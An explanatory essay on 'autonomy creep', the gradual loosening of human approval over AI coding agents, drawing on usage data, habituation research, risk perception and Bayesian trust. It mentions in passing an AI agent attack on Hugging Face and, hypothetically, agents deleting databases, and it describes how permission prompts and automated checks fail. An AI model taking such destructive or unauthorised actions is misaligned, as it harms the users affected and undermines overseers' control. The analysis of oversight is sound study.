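# Do salient incidents reverse the gradual acceptance of AI autonomy?

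## What autonomy creep is and what could reverse it

Autonomy creep is the gradual expansion of what AI systems may do without human approval. People who work with these systems, and the organisations that deploy them, tend to grant a little more freedom at a time, and each increase soon seems ordinary. A serious accident might interrupt this by alarming users, drawing attention from the press and politicians, and leading companies or governments to withdraw some of the freedom they had allowed. Psychologists and disaster researchers were gathering evidence on how long such alarm lasts well before AI agents existed, and records of how people use those agents now add to that evidence.

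### From approving each action to letting the agent run

The process is easiest to see in programming. A coding agent is an AI system that writes code, reads and edits files on a developer's computer, runs commands, and can often access the internet. For a long time, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, by default waited for the user's approval before each action.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. The agent asks to run the test, and she reads the command and approves it. It asks to edit a file, and she approves that too. After a few days she has seen the same test command forty times, so she clicks "don't ask again". Later she writes a standing rule that allows any Python command. In practice this allows almost anything, since a Python program can do most of what she can do herself. A month later, she starts her sessions in a mode that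 skips the prompts. She never decides to stop supervising the agent, but each step gives it a new permission, meaning an action or kind of access that it may use without a person approving the individual case.

The developer is invented, but her steps are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had either used the mode that skips prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began in that mode. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule like hers, and that share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week.

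*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five roles for the user as an agent's autonomy rises: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It argues that developers can make the level of autonomy a deliberate design choice. Autonomy creep occurs when the level changes without anyone choosing it, which can happen even if nobody grants new permission. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) uses the term "overextension of delegated authority" for cases in which permission given for one purpose gradually comes to cover broader activities because nobody renews, narrows or revokes it.

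### Anthropic's measurements, and two ways to read them

The central measurements come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions. Among Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approve. This share rose gradually with experience, to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions (a turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops).

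The 99.9th percentile of turn length also rose, from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The rise was smooth across model releases, whereas better models alone should have produced jumps. The 99.9th percentile then fell somewhat from mid-January, during a period when the number of users doubled.

Anthropic interprets the two rising rates as a change in how people supervise the agent. Someone who approves every action has little reason to interrupt, because she can refuse at the prompt, while someone who lets the agent run has to watch it and step in. On this reading, experienced users have given up many small, mostly trivial decisions and kept the power to intervene when it matters. Anthropic's follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), fits this reading fairly well. In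 some 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions on what to do and only 20% of the decisions on how to do it. A prompt from someone an automated classifier rated as expert in the task led to about 12 agent actions, compared with about 5 for a novice. The people who best understood the work delegated more of it, which is hard to explain by carelessness alone.

I don't think the interruption rate alone can support that argument, though, because most interruptions have little to do with danger. In Anthropic's breakdown, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found a similar pattern: 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong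 way, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Interrupting also works well when the agent is taking a clumsy approach to a problem, but it may come too late to stop the agent from deleting a database.

Both curves also have more mundane explanations. Anthropic points out that experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more human input. It also notes that the old default pushed everyone towards manual approval at first, so part of the rise in auto-approval may be users adjusting the settings to suit themselves. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025 while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, so interruptions can rise or fall for innocent reasons. The auto-approval curve covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. A user needed about five sessions a day to reach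 750 by the following February, and such heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

### The habituation argument and the counter-claim

The more pessimistic reading of the same curves rests on habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. Approval prompts are a repeated stimulus, and the right answer is nearly always yes. The user approves, nothing bad happens, and she reads a little less of the next request. Eventually she turns the requests off, since they take time and have never prevented a problem. Each uneventful step serves as evidence for taking the next, and nothing within the process stops it. The evidence is poor, because a long run of good outcomes is also what one would expect if disasters were possible but rare. Organisations can go the same way. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes the security researcher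 Johann Rehberger, who writes that vendors and organisations "lower their guard or skip human oversight entirely" because it worked last time.

The most direct evidence for autonomy creep is an experiment that Anthropic reported in August 2026. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, so the exact percentages deserve some suspicion. These problems are less likely to explain the decline within a session. In ordinary use, people approved 97% of permission prompts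 but rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they do still read some of what it shows them. They seem to stop paying attention to small, frequent requests. Willison, commenting on the figures, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and notes that the automated check would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for the same thing over months, following 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. Between the first and last tenth of each reviewer's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. They may, however, have learned that the agents' code was good, in which case approving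 more of it was sensible. Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation, because the reviewers whose approvals rose most were also the ones whose comments fell most. But reviewers comment largely on faults, so better code would also get fewer comments. The study didn't measure code quality, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Some people probably become less careful about what they let agents do, some actively intervene in agents' work, and some do both. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed software practitioners and found that 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, while 69.2% said they interrupted or redirected agents at work.

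The counterargument to habituation is that vivid incidents raise the baseline of caution again. This baseline is the level of concern, checking or restriction that people or institutions treat as normal at a given time. Creep lowers it gradually as long as nothing goes wrong, and an event such as the July 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents interrupts that process for everyone who hears of it. Willison half assumes this when he wonders whether anyone will care about a known security weakness if it hasn't caused headline-grabbing harm. Some evidence from individual users supports the claim. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports that users were significantly less willing to grant permissions after an agent had made a mistake. One developer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had become more cautious after reading "horror stories"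 about agents, but another had worried about permissions at first and "stopped caring" after seeing the same requests repeatedly.

### Spike, reset and absorption

Suppose, as a made-up example, that people at a company check 40 of every 100 agent actions before the actions run, and one day an agent deletes a customer database. Three things might then happen to the share of actions they check.

It might climb to 70 within two weeks and be back at 40 six months later, once people have stopped talking about the database. This is a **spike**, a rise in caution that fades when people stop paying attention to the incident.

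Or it might climb to 70, fall to 55, and stay there long after the staff have stopped talking about the incident. That is a **reset**, a rise in the baseline that persists after attention fades.

Or the rate of checking might hardly change. The staff conclude that agents sometimes delete things, someone restores the backup, and six months later they are checking 35 actions in 100. This is called **absorption**. People treat the incident as normal, and the baseline stays where it was or drops, with no break in the trend at the accident.

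Two weeks after the accident, the measurement is 70 in both the spike and the reset. Only a second measurement, months later, can distinguish them, so a poll taken in the week of a scandal is not evidence of a reset, however alarming its results.

Creep also affects how much of the rise appears to have lasted. If the company had been making one fewer check per hundred each month, its rate would have fallen from 40 to 34 after six months without the accident, so a reading of 40 at that point would mean that some of the rise had survived. A reset to 55 followed by creep at the old pace would delay the decline without slowing it, and the company would be back at 40 in fifteen months.

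### Concern and permissions

Caution can rise in one person's reaction, in public opinion, and in the rules and permissions that set what AI systems may do. These are only weakly connected, so one person's fright may not turn into public worry, and public worry may not lead to restrictions.

Wu and colleagues surveyed individual developers and found that 64% were very or extremely concerned about excessive agent permissions. But none of the 80 pairings of a concern with a safeguard, such as restricting what the agent could reach, showed a significant association. Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or bad practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents.

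This does not show that hearing of incidents makes people careless. The survey questioned developers only once and relied on their own reports, and people who approve things freely may run into more trouble. It also counted everyday problems, such as passwords left in generated code, which are much less vivid than a disaster. Still, the result is some evidence against the expectation that knowing the risks leads to tighter control on its own.

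Part of the reason is that a click on "don't ask again" remains in force until somebody finds the setting and removes it, so an alarmed user can still be running with permissions granted months earlier. Private alarm also often doesn't affect public opinion. Most mishaps frighten only one developer or team, and opinion can shift only if other people hear of the event and think it concerns them.

Vendors, administrators and legislators set permissions, not the public, and they have their own reasons. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic switched new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans from manual approval to the automated check. Users who had never picked a setting were switched regardless of how they felt about agents. This counts as an extension of permissions because a person no longer approves each case. But by the company's own figures, checking also improved, so a count of permissions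 does not measure danger. The software blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, while the testers let most of them through.

Institutions can be slow to act even when they are the ones harmed. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes a case in which an institution tightened its review requirements only after at least two disruptions within months. But once institutions act, the restriction doesn't depend on anyone staying afraid. An administrator who fixes a strict setting for a whole company raises the baseline even for employees who never heard of the accident or have forgotten it. Most incidents will frighten someone, and a few will briefly frighten a whole country. What makes an incident produce a reset?

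## How a faded response returns

The simplest analogue of an incident that restores caution is a shock that revives a faded reflex. The sea slug *Aplysia* pulls in its gill when touched, but does so less and less if harmless touches continue, a decline called habituation. An electric shock can bring the withdrawal back. Researchers have studied such recoveries for decades in slugs, cats, rats, crabs and humans, and they still disagree about the cause. Some think the shock undoes the habituation. Others think it leaves the habituation intact and adds a general increase in responsiveness that wears off by itself. If AI incidents worked in the second way, they would mostly produce temporary spikes in caution.

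### The features of habituation

The psychologists Thompson and Spencer listed nine features of habituation in 1966. Rankin, Abrams and colleagues (2008) reviewed the list in *Habituation Revisited* after a meeting of specialists, changed little of substance and added a tenth feature. A decline counts as habituation only if neither dulled senses nor tired muscles can explain it. Disturbing the animal, for example with an unexpected noise, is a good check because it would not revive an exhausted muscle.

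The list describes simple responses in many species, but the developer and her permission prompts make it easier to follow. The prompt is the stimulus, and the care with which she reads it is the response. With repetition the response falls and then levels off, sometimes after a brief rise. It falls faster or further when the stimulus is more frequent or weaker, and a very intense stimulus may cause no measurable fall. Repetition can still have an effect after the response has levelled off, for instance by delaying its recovery. If that holds for prompts, a developer who stopped reading them in March may still be getting harder to alert in June.

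After a break from the stimulus, the response returns at least in part, which researchers call spontaneous recovery. After several rounds of repetition and rest, the response falls more quickly or further. Some of the decline can last for hours, days or weeks, and this long-term habituation is the feature that Rankin and colleagues added. Habituation is also partly specific to the stimulus, so someone who no longer reads a familiar test command may still read an unfamiliar one.

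The other two features involve a second, different stimulus. In **dishabituation**, this stimulus restores the response to the original one. If the second stimulus is repeated, it restores the response less each time, which researchers call the **habituation of dishabituation**.

Researchers often misuse the term "dishabituation," according to *Auditory Stimulation Dishabituates Olfactory Responses via Noradrenergic Cortical Modulation* (2009). An animal that has stopped responding to one smell and then responds to another has shown only that it can tell the smells apart. Dishabituation requires a renewed response to the first smell. In that experiment, the animals responded to the old smell again after hearing a sound. By the same standard, the test of dishabituation in a developer whose database was deleted is how carefully she reads the next routine prompt, not how horrified she is by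 the deletion.

A disturbance can also be too weak to restore a habituated response. Stahlman and co-workers (2011) let crabs habituate to the sight of a mock predator and then played them a noise. Ten seconds at 89 decibels produced no significant recovery, but fifty seconds at 95 decibels brought the withdrawal response back. Since both the length and the loudness changed, we can't tell which mattered. Stronger disturbances usually restore more of the response, though *Habituation as optimal filtering* (2024) describes this as typical rather than universal.

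### Two processes at once

The dual-process theory of Groves and Thompson (1970), in *Habituation*, is the best-known version of the view that a shock adds only a temporary effect. It holds that a repeated stimulus can set off two processes in the nervous system. One weakens the pathway from the stimulus to the response with each repetition. The other, sensitization, raises the animal's general state of arousal. Sensitization grows with the intensity of the stimulus and fades without any further event. The two processes develop independently, and an observer sees only their net result.

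This explains several items on the list. A response may rise before it falls because arousal builds up faster than the pathway weakens. Strong stimuli seem to resist habituation because they cause more arousal. In an example from Florida State University teaching notes, which uses shocks of 7, 25 and 45 volts, the strongest shock may cause as much habituation as the weakest, but more sensitization hides it. Groves and Thompson supported the theory with experiments on a leg reflex in cats with severed spinal cords and on the startle response of intact rats.

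On this theory, a shock temporarily strengthens the response by raising arousal but does not change the weakened pathway. An animal tested immediately therefore shows dishabituation, and when it is tested later the habituation seems to have returned, although it was present throughout.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an animal's response began at 100 and has habituated to 40, where it stays. A shock adds 50, and the added amount halves in each period that follows. The animal also has a second response, which has never habituated and is at 100. Because arousal is general, the shock adds 50 to that one too.

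| Time | Added by the shock | Habituated response | Response that never habituated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shock | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| Just after the shock | 50 | 90 | 150 |
| One period later | 25 | 65 | 125 |
| Two periods later | 12.5 | 52.5 | 112.5 |
| Three periods later | 6.25 | 46.25 | 106.25 |

After three periods, the habituated response is at about 46, nearly its level before the shock. Suppose a second, similar shock adds only 30 because the animal has experienced this kind of shock before. The response rises to about 76, compared with 90 the first time, and falls to about 45 three periods later.

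These numbers produce a spike because, by assumption, whatever the shock adds shrinks towards zero. A reset would require the shock to raise the 40 itself or add something that lasts. The dual-process theory allows for a lasting addition. Prescott (1998), in *Interactions between Depression and Facilitation within Neural Networks*, notes that a strong enough repeated stimulus can produce lasting sensitization instead of habituation.

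### Accounts in which the habituation itself gives way

The Russian physiologist Sokolov proposed in the 1960s that the nervous system builds a model of its surroundings and compares each stimulus with it. The nervous system responds when a stimulus doesn't match the model, but a stimulus that keeps recurring becomes part of the model, so the response to it fades. A disturbance interferes with this process, and the nervous system then treats the familiar stimulus, to some extent, as new.

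Wagner's SOP model (short for "sometimes opponent processes") is more explicit, and Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues (2019) used it in *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* to simulate all ten features. In this model, memory represents a stimulus by a large set of elements. Each element is inactive, active or refractory, and the stimulus can activate only inactive ones. In their standard example, a brief stimulus activates 80% of the elements. At each later moment, 10% of the active elements become refractory and 2% of the refractory ones become inactive again. Because recovery is slow, many elements are still refractory when the stimulus returns 32 moments later, and activity peaks at about half its first height. Nearly all the elements are available again by about moment 250.

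That explains short-term habituation, but in the model, long-term habituation depends on the animal learning to associate the stimulus with the place where it occurs. The place alone then moves elements into the refractory state, so an expected stimulus produces a weak response even the next day.

Dishabituation follows from a limit on how much the system can process at once. *The Sometimes Context-Specific Habituation* (2021) explains that a distracting stimulus competes with the familiar one, so the familiar stimulus's elements return to the inactive state sooner. More of them are then available when the familiar stimulus appears again.

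None of the three theories has displaced the others. Hall and Rodríguez (2017), in *Habituation and Conditioning*, object that the dual-process theory's account of habituation itself "does little more than restate the basic observation". Evidence is mixed on the role that Wagner's SOP model gives to context. A 1991 review by Hall concluded that habituation did not depend on context in the way the model requires, while Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, collect evidence that it sometimes does depend on context.

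In the invented example, a shock that only undid most of the habituation could also lift the response from 40 to 90. The recovery would be the same size as with added arousal, but a response that never habituated would stay at 100 instead of rising to 150. Arousal also dies down with time whether or not the original stimulus returns, while a response restored by undoing habituation should stay up until repetition wears it down again.

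If the deleted database caused sensitization, the developer would be warier of everything for a while, including things she had never stopped checking, such as emails that ask for her password. If it caused only dishabituation, she would start reading permission prompts again but treat the emails as she did before.

### A test on people

If dishabituation is only added arousal, the people whose arousal rises most after a disturbance should show the largest recovery. Steiner and Barry (2014), in *The mechanism of dishabituation*, tested this with 24 students. Each heard ten identical soft tones, then one of a different pitch, then the original tone again. The students heard the sequence twice, once with no task and once while silently counting the tones. Electrodes on their fingers recorded how well the skin conducted electricity. Steiner and Barry used the background level of conductance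 as the measure of arousal and the brief rise after each tone as the response.

The response declined over the ten tones, rose for the odd one, and was larger for the next ordinary tone than for the tenth, which indicates dishabituation. Arousal also rose after the odd tone, but the two increases were only weakly correlated across students (0.21 when they had no task and 0.17 when they counted, neither statistically significant). Steiner and Barry conclude that the odd tone disrupted habituation, and that the level of arousal at the time determines the size of the resulting response. They had reached a similar conclusion in 2011, but only for tones that the students could ignore. The tones in that study came five to seven seconds apart, and when they mattered to the task, the response to the odd one hadn't finished before the next began. The later study left 13 to 15 seconds between tones.

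This counts against the dual-process theory, but not decisively. With 24 people and the one-sided tests that Steiner and Barry used, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest link. It also compared changes between single tones, which are noisy measurements. The odd tone was no louder than the others, and a mild surprise may work mainly by disrupting habituation even if a frightening event works mainly through arousal. Stahlman's results with the crabs suggest a similar mixture, in which distraction and sensitization are separate processes that interact.

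### What the sea slugs showed

Stricter tests in *Aplysia* suggest that dishabituation is not only sensitization on top of habituation. If it were, anything that produced one should produce the other, at the same age, at the same time and in the same parts of the body. Marcus and colleagues (1988) found that under some conditions a strong stimulus suppressed a reflex that had not been habituated for a few minutes before enhancing it, while a habituated reflex recovered without this initial suppression. *Dishabituation and sensitization emerge as separate processes during development in Aplysia* (Rankin and Carew, 1988) found that the two appear at different stages of the young animal's development.

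Dishabituation and sensitization can also differ in location. In *Neural circuit of tail-elicited siphon withdrawal in aplysia* (2004), Bristol, Sutton and Carew cut selected nerves to trace the reflex on each side of the body. Sensitization stayed on one side, but dishabituation appeared on both, which suggests that dishabituation uses a connection between the sides that sensitization does not.

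Defenders of a single process could answer by pointing to the suppression. Hawkins, Cohen and colleagues (1998), in *Relationship between dishabituation, sensitization, and inhibition*, shocked freely moving animals on the tail or the mantle and measured the size and length of their withdrawals. Whether suppression appeared depended on the type of shock, the measurement and the time of the test. They argued that the supposed difference between dishabituation and sensitization might come largely from the way this suppression interacts with habituation.

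Later work by some of the same researchers found some support for both explanations. Hawkins, Cohen and Kandel (2006), in *Dishabituation in Aplysia can involve either reversal of habituation or superimposed sensitization*, used a simplified preparation in which the suppression does not occur. With one of their two test stimuli, the recovery 2.5 minutes after a shock seemed to come from a reversal of habituation, but by 12.5 minutes it seemed to come from sensitization. So even in one small reflex, what looks like a single recovery can have different causes at different times.

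### When the shock itself is repeated

The invented example gives a lower figure for the second shock because of the habituation of dishabituation, in which a distraction revives a faded response less as it is repeated. Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues reproduced this in their simulations by inserting the same distracting stimulus in three successive sessions. It still revived the response in the third session, but by less, partly because the distraction had become expected. An experiment on rats that Hall and Rodríguez describe fits this idea, although it concerned the prevention of habituation, not recovery from it. Rats normally drink more of a new flavour once they have tried it. A second flavour given soon after the first interfered with this increase if it was new to the rats, but not if it was familiar.

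Harmful stimuli may have a different effect. *Neurophysiological measurements of planarian brain activity* (2024) describes flatworms that habituated to a weak vibration and then received a burst of unpleasant ultraviolet light. The light revived the response in each of three sessions, and the reaction to the light itself did not decline significantly. The study used seven preparations and three exposures, so it could have missed a slow decline.

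Repeating a shock can even make its effect last longer in *Aplysia*. *Short-Term and Long-Term Sensitization Differentially Alters the Composition of an Anterograde Transport Complex in Aplysia* uses one round of shocks to produce short-term sensitization and four rounds, half an hour apart, to produce the long-term form. *Nociceptive Biology of Molluscs and Arthropods* reports both forms in slugs after staged attacks by lobsters, so electric shocks are not the only cause.

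A series of mild, similar incidents should therefore restore less of the faded response each time, while a series of injuries spaced out over time could build up a lasting wariness. This long-term sensitization is the closest laboratory equivalent of a reset.

### From reflexes to public concern

The analogy works best for one person at a screen. Permission prompts are frequent, weak and similar to one another, and responses fade fastest under those conditions. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, refusals of a planted dangerous command fell within a single session, which is close to the timescale of laboratory experiments. People reject an agent's plans more readily than its permission prompts. This may be because they have habituated only to the prompts, or simply because a plan contains more to disagree with.

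The idea of recovery is harder to apply, even to this experiment, because the refusal rates measure how testers reacted to the dangerous command. To show dishabituation, a study would have to measure how carefully testers read ordinary prompts before and after that command. To show sensitization, it would also have to measure how they responded to something that had never become routine.

*Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* extends the list from reflexes to rewards and derives a prediction from each feature. For example, an animal that can earn a reward every 10 seconds should slow down more within a session than one that can earn it every 100 seconds. Experimenters can test this in an afternoon and other predictions in a few days. No comparable tests support extending the list to public concern over years.

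Some features are at least plausible at that scale. People probably react less to familiar news than to strange news, and a minor mishap may change nothing, like the quieter noise in the crab experiment. Other features look doubtful, such as spontaneous recovery, which would imply that people grow more worried about AI when they stop hearing about it. The reflex experiments give no reason to expect that. Nor can they be used to estimate how long public alarm takes to halve, because the periods in the table have no defined length and the longest effects listed by Rankin and colleagues last for weeks. That estimate would need evidence about how people react to disasters.

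Unlike a single organism, a public is made up of people who respond differently. Average concern can double because a few people become terrified while everyone else stays calm, and most people learn of an incident only because somebody chose to report it. It is also unclear what the repeated stimulus would be. If it is the ordinary use of AI, an incident is a disturbance that might revive caution, but if it is news of AI incidents, each new incident is another repetition. Both could be true for one person reading a single headline.

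The largest difference is that incidents carry information. The students learned nothing from Steiner and Barry's odd tone about whether the ordinary tones were dangerous, which is why its effect on their response to the next ordinary tone was interesting. A developer who has been approving an agent's prompts learns a good deal about the agent when it deletes a database. She may read the next prompt carefully because the shock revived an old reflex, or because she now has a reason to think the agent is less reliable than she thought.

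## How one failure changes judgments of risk and trust in machines

The developer who reads prompts more carefully after losing a database may have changed her mind about the agent. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people estimate dangers, and since at least the early 1990s, they have studied how people judge a machine that has failed in front of them. Researchers in both fields find that a single bad event can shift opinion more than a long run of uneventful ones. It is harder to say whether the shift is a mistake, and most experiments end too soon to show how long it lasts.

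### Events that are easy to remember

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, people listened to a list containing famous names of one sex and a slightly larger number of less famous names of the other. Most listeners thought the sex with the famous names was the larger group, apparently because they could remember more of those names.

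This shortcut works well when things are memorable because they are common, but a deleted database is memorable for other reasons. The developer can remember that afternoon in detail, but she remembers almost nothing of the thousands of commands that ran without trouble. If she estimates the agent's reliability by searching her memory, she will probably overestimate its failure rate after the accident, just as she probably underestimated it before. Her estimate should drift down again as the memory fades, even if the agent is exactly as dangerous as it was, so a rise in caution that rests only on availability should be temporary.

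### Dread, unfamiliarity and signal value

People also fear some hazards more than others for reasons unrelated to memory. In *Perception of Risk*, Slovic (1987) reviewed surveys in which people rated dozens of hazards on many qualities, and found that most of the ratings reflected two factors. The first, dread, was high for hazards that people felt they could not control and that might kill many at once. The second, unfamiliarity, was high for hazards that were new, hard to observe or poorly understood. Nuclear power scored high on both. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it.

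Slovic also argued that the effect of an accident depends on its **signal value**, or how much it seems to reveal about the likelihood of further and worse events. A train crash can kill many people yet cause little disturbance beyond their families and friends, because trains are familiar and well understood. A small accident in an unfamiliar system can have enormous consequences if people take it as a warning, as they did after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

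AI agents are new, and even their developers find it hard to explain what the agents do, so an incident that harms few people could still have a high signal value. The same incident should cause less alarm once agents are as familiar as trains. Signal value, unlike availability, also gives people a lasting reason for caution, because if an accident shows that a system is more dangerous than they thought, that remains true after they stop thinking about the accident.

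### The extra road deaths after 11 September 2001

The best-known estimate of how dread affects behaviour concerns the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, uses "dread risk" more narrowly than Slovic, to mean a rare event that kills many people at once. He reasoned that if Americans avoided planes after the attacks and some drove instead, road deaths should have risen, because driving 12 miles carries about the same risk of death as a nonstop flight.

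Air passenger miles in October, November and December 2001 were 20%, 17% and 12% lower than in the same months of 2000. Nobody recorded how many of the people who avoided flying drove instead, so Gigerenzer checked whether driving had grown unusually fast, especially on rural interstate highways, which carry much of the long-distance traffic. The table shows the growth in miles driven compared with the same months a year earlier.

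| Period | All roads | Rural interstates |
|---|---|---|
| January–August 2001 | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| October–December 2001 | 2.8% | 5.2% |
| January–March 2002 | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| April–September 2002 | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| October 2002–March 2003 | 0.5% | −0.2% |

He estimated the deaths by comparing the number of fatal crashes in each month with the average for that month in 1996–2000. He raised this baseline by nine crashes a month because 2001 had been slightly worse than average even before the attacks. Fatal crashes exceeded the baseline in each of the next 12 months, by 1,505 in total. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that comes to 1,595 deaths, about six times the 256 passengers who died on the four planes. After a year, fatal crashes returned to the baseline.

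Gigerenzer concludes that the change in travel lasted about 12 months, which would make it a spike. The crash figures fit this, but the driving figures do not show it clearly. The last row of the table compares driving with a winter after the attacks, so growth near zero means people were still driving about as much as they had that winter. A return to the old trend would have required a fall of roughly 1% on all roads and 2% on rural interstates. If deaths fell but driving did not, the extra miles probably explain only part of the deaths.

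Other researchers have disputed the estimate, which depends heavily on the baseline. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), Gigerenzer had covered only the last three months of 2001 and counted 353 extra deaths. A baseline that uses the trend in deaths from 2000 to 2001 gives 1,018 for the same three months. A reply, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?*, raised a more basic doubt. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from group totals. National totals cannot show that the people who died in the extra crashes would otherwise have flown.

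Su and colleagues argued in 2009 that driving had not increased. They found more road deaths only in the Northeast, where stress may have made people drive worse. But driving per inhabitant grew faster than its recent average in 36 of the 50 states and Washington, D.C., which counts against their first claim. Stress may well have played a part, because deaths per mile driven rose by 4.2% in the last three months of 2001, and by 10.7% in the Northeast, and extra driving alone would not raise that rate. New security checks had also made flying less convenient, so some people may have chosen to drive for that reason rather than out of fear.

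The same kind of fear led to different behaviour elsewhere. After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, Spaniards took fewer trains for about two months but did not drive more. *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) found that Londoners used the underground less after the July 2005 bombings, and examined whether more cyclists were harmed as a result. In the United States, the amount of highway per inhabitant was a better predictor of where driving increased than distance from New York. How people act on a fear seems to depend a good deal on their alternatives.

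### Learning from rare events

People who learn about a danger only from their own experience tend to underestimate it until something happens. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, had people choose between gambles. Half read the odds. The others could press two buttons as often as they liked to see what each one paid, then made one choice that counted. In one problem, people chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a one-in-ten chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who pressed the buttons.

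One reason is that people stopped testing the buttons early, often after about seven presses each. A loss that occurs on one press in ten has a 48% chance of not appearing in seven presses. People also gave more weight to their latest presses, so even a loss they had seen could stop influencing them after a few harmless ones.

Suppose that an agent destroys something important once in every 1,000 sessions, and that many developers have each run 500 sessions. About 61% of them will never have seen it happen, so the rate in their own experience is zero. About 30% will have seen it once, a rate of one in 500, which is double the true rate. The average across all the developers is correct, but judging from their own experience, most would underestimate the risk and a minority would overestimate it. A developer's first accident can immediately turn an underestimate into an overestimate.

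The 61% also hear about widely reported incidents. They learn that the failure can happen, but usually not how many sessions ended without one, so they have no good way to estimate the failure rate from the news.

### How far one failure should change a belief

A simple calculation shows that a large reaction to one event can be reasonable, even though the examples so far may make it look like a mistake.

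Suppose that a new AI system is either sound, with a 1% chance of a serious failure each year, or unsound, with a 10% chance. An observer thinks there is a 10% chance that it is unsound. Then it fails. Out of 1,000 such systems, 100 would be unsound and 900 sound. In one year, about 10 of the unsound systems and 9 of the sound ones would fail, so 10 failures in 19 come from unsound systems. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

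P(unsound, given a failure) = (0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 53%

The observer now thinks there is about a 53% chance that the system is unsound, up from 10%. She puts the chance of a failure in the coming year at 5.7%, up from 1.9%.

Years without a failure bring the belief that the system is unsound back down, but slowly. Such a year has a probability of 99% if the system is sound and 90% if it is unsound, so it divides the odds that the system is unsound by only 1.1. The failure multiplied those odds by 10, so it takes about 24 years without another failure to undo its effect (1.1^24 ≈ 9.85).

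| Time | Belief that the system is unsound | Expected chance of failure in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 10% | 1.9% |
| Just after it | 53% | 5.7% |
| After 1 quiet year | 50% | 5.5% |
| After 5 quiet years | 41% | 4.7% |
| After 10 quiet years | 30% | 3.7% |
| After 24 quiet years | 10% | 1.9% |

This observer's trust falls at once and takes decades to return, even though she has no vivid memories and feels no dread. She learns little from an uneventful year because both kinds of system usually have one. So people are not necessarily irrational when they lose trust faster than they gain it. By the standard of this example, relaxing after a few months of alarm is a mistake.

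The result depends on the observer being unsure about the system beforehand. If she already knew that the yearly risk was 1%, a failure would not change her estimate. Slovic's train crash is close to this case, because most people think they know how dangerous trains are. If she had initially thought there was a 1% chance that the system was unsound, the failure would have raised that to only about 9%, although undoing the change would still take 24 years. In the original example, a second failure immediately after the first would raise the probability from 53% to about 92%. Repeated failures therefore add to alarm, unlike the repeated distractions in the reflex experiments, which restored less of the response each time.

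The example also assumes that the system never changes. Companies replace AI models within months and try to fix what went wrong, so a failure may be weak evidence about the version people are using a year later. That could justify relaxing much sooner, though a new version may also have new faults. Twenty-four identical systems that each ran for a year without incident would also provide the same evidence as one system that did so for 24 years, so a model with many users could regain trust quickly.

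Finally, the table is for an observer who hears about every failure. If companies can hide failures, a year with none reported is weaker evidence of safety, and caution should fall even more slowly than in the table.

### Trust in a machine after a fault

Much of the research on trust in automation builds on an experiment that Lee and Moray published in 1992. As *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes it, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could set to automatic or manual control. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. A pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked well, dropped sharply after each fault, and then recovered over the following trials.

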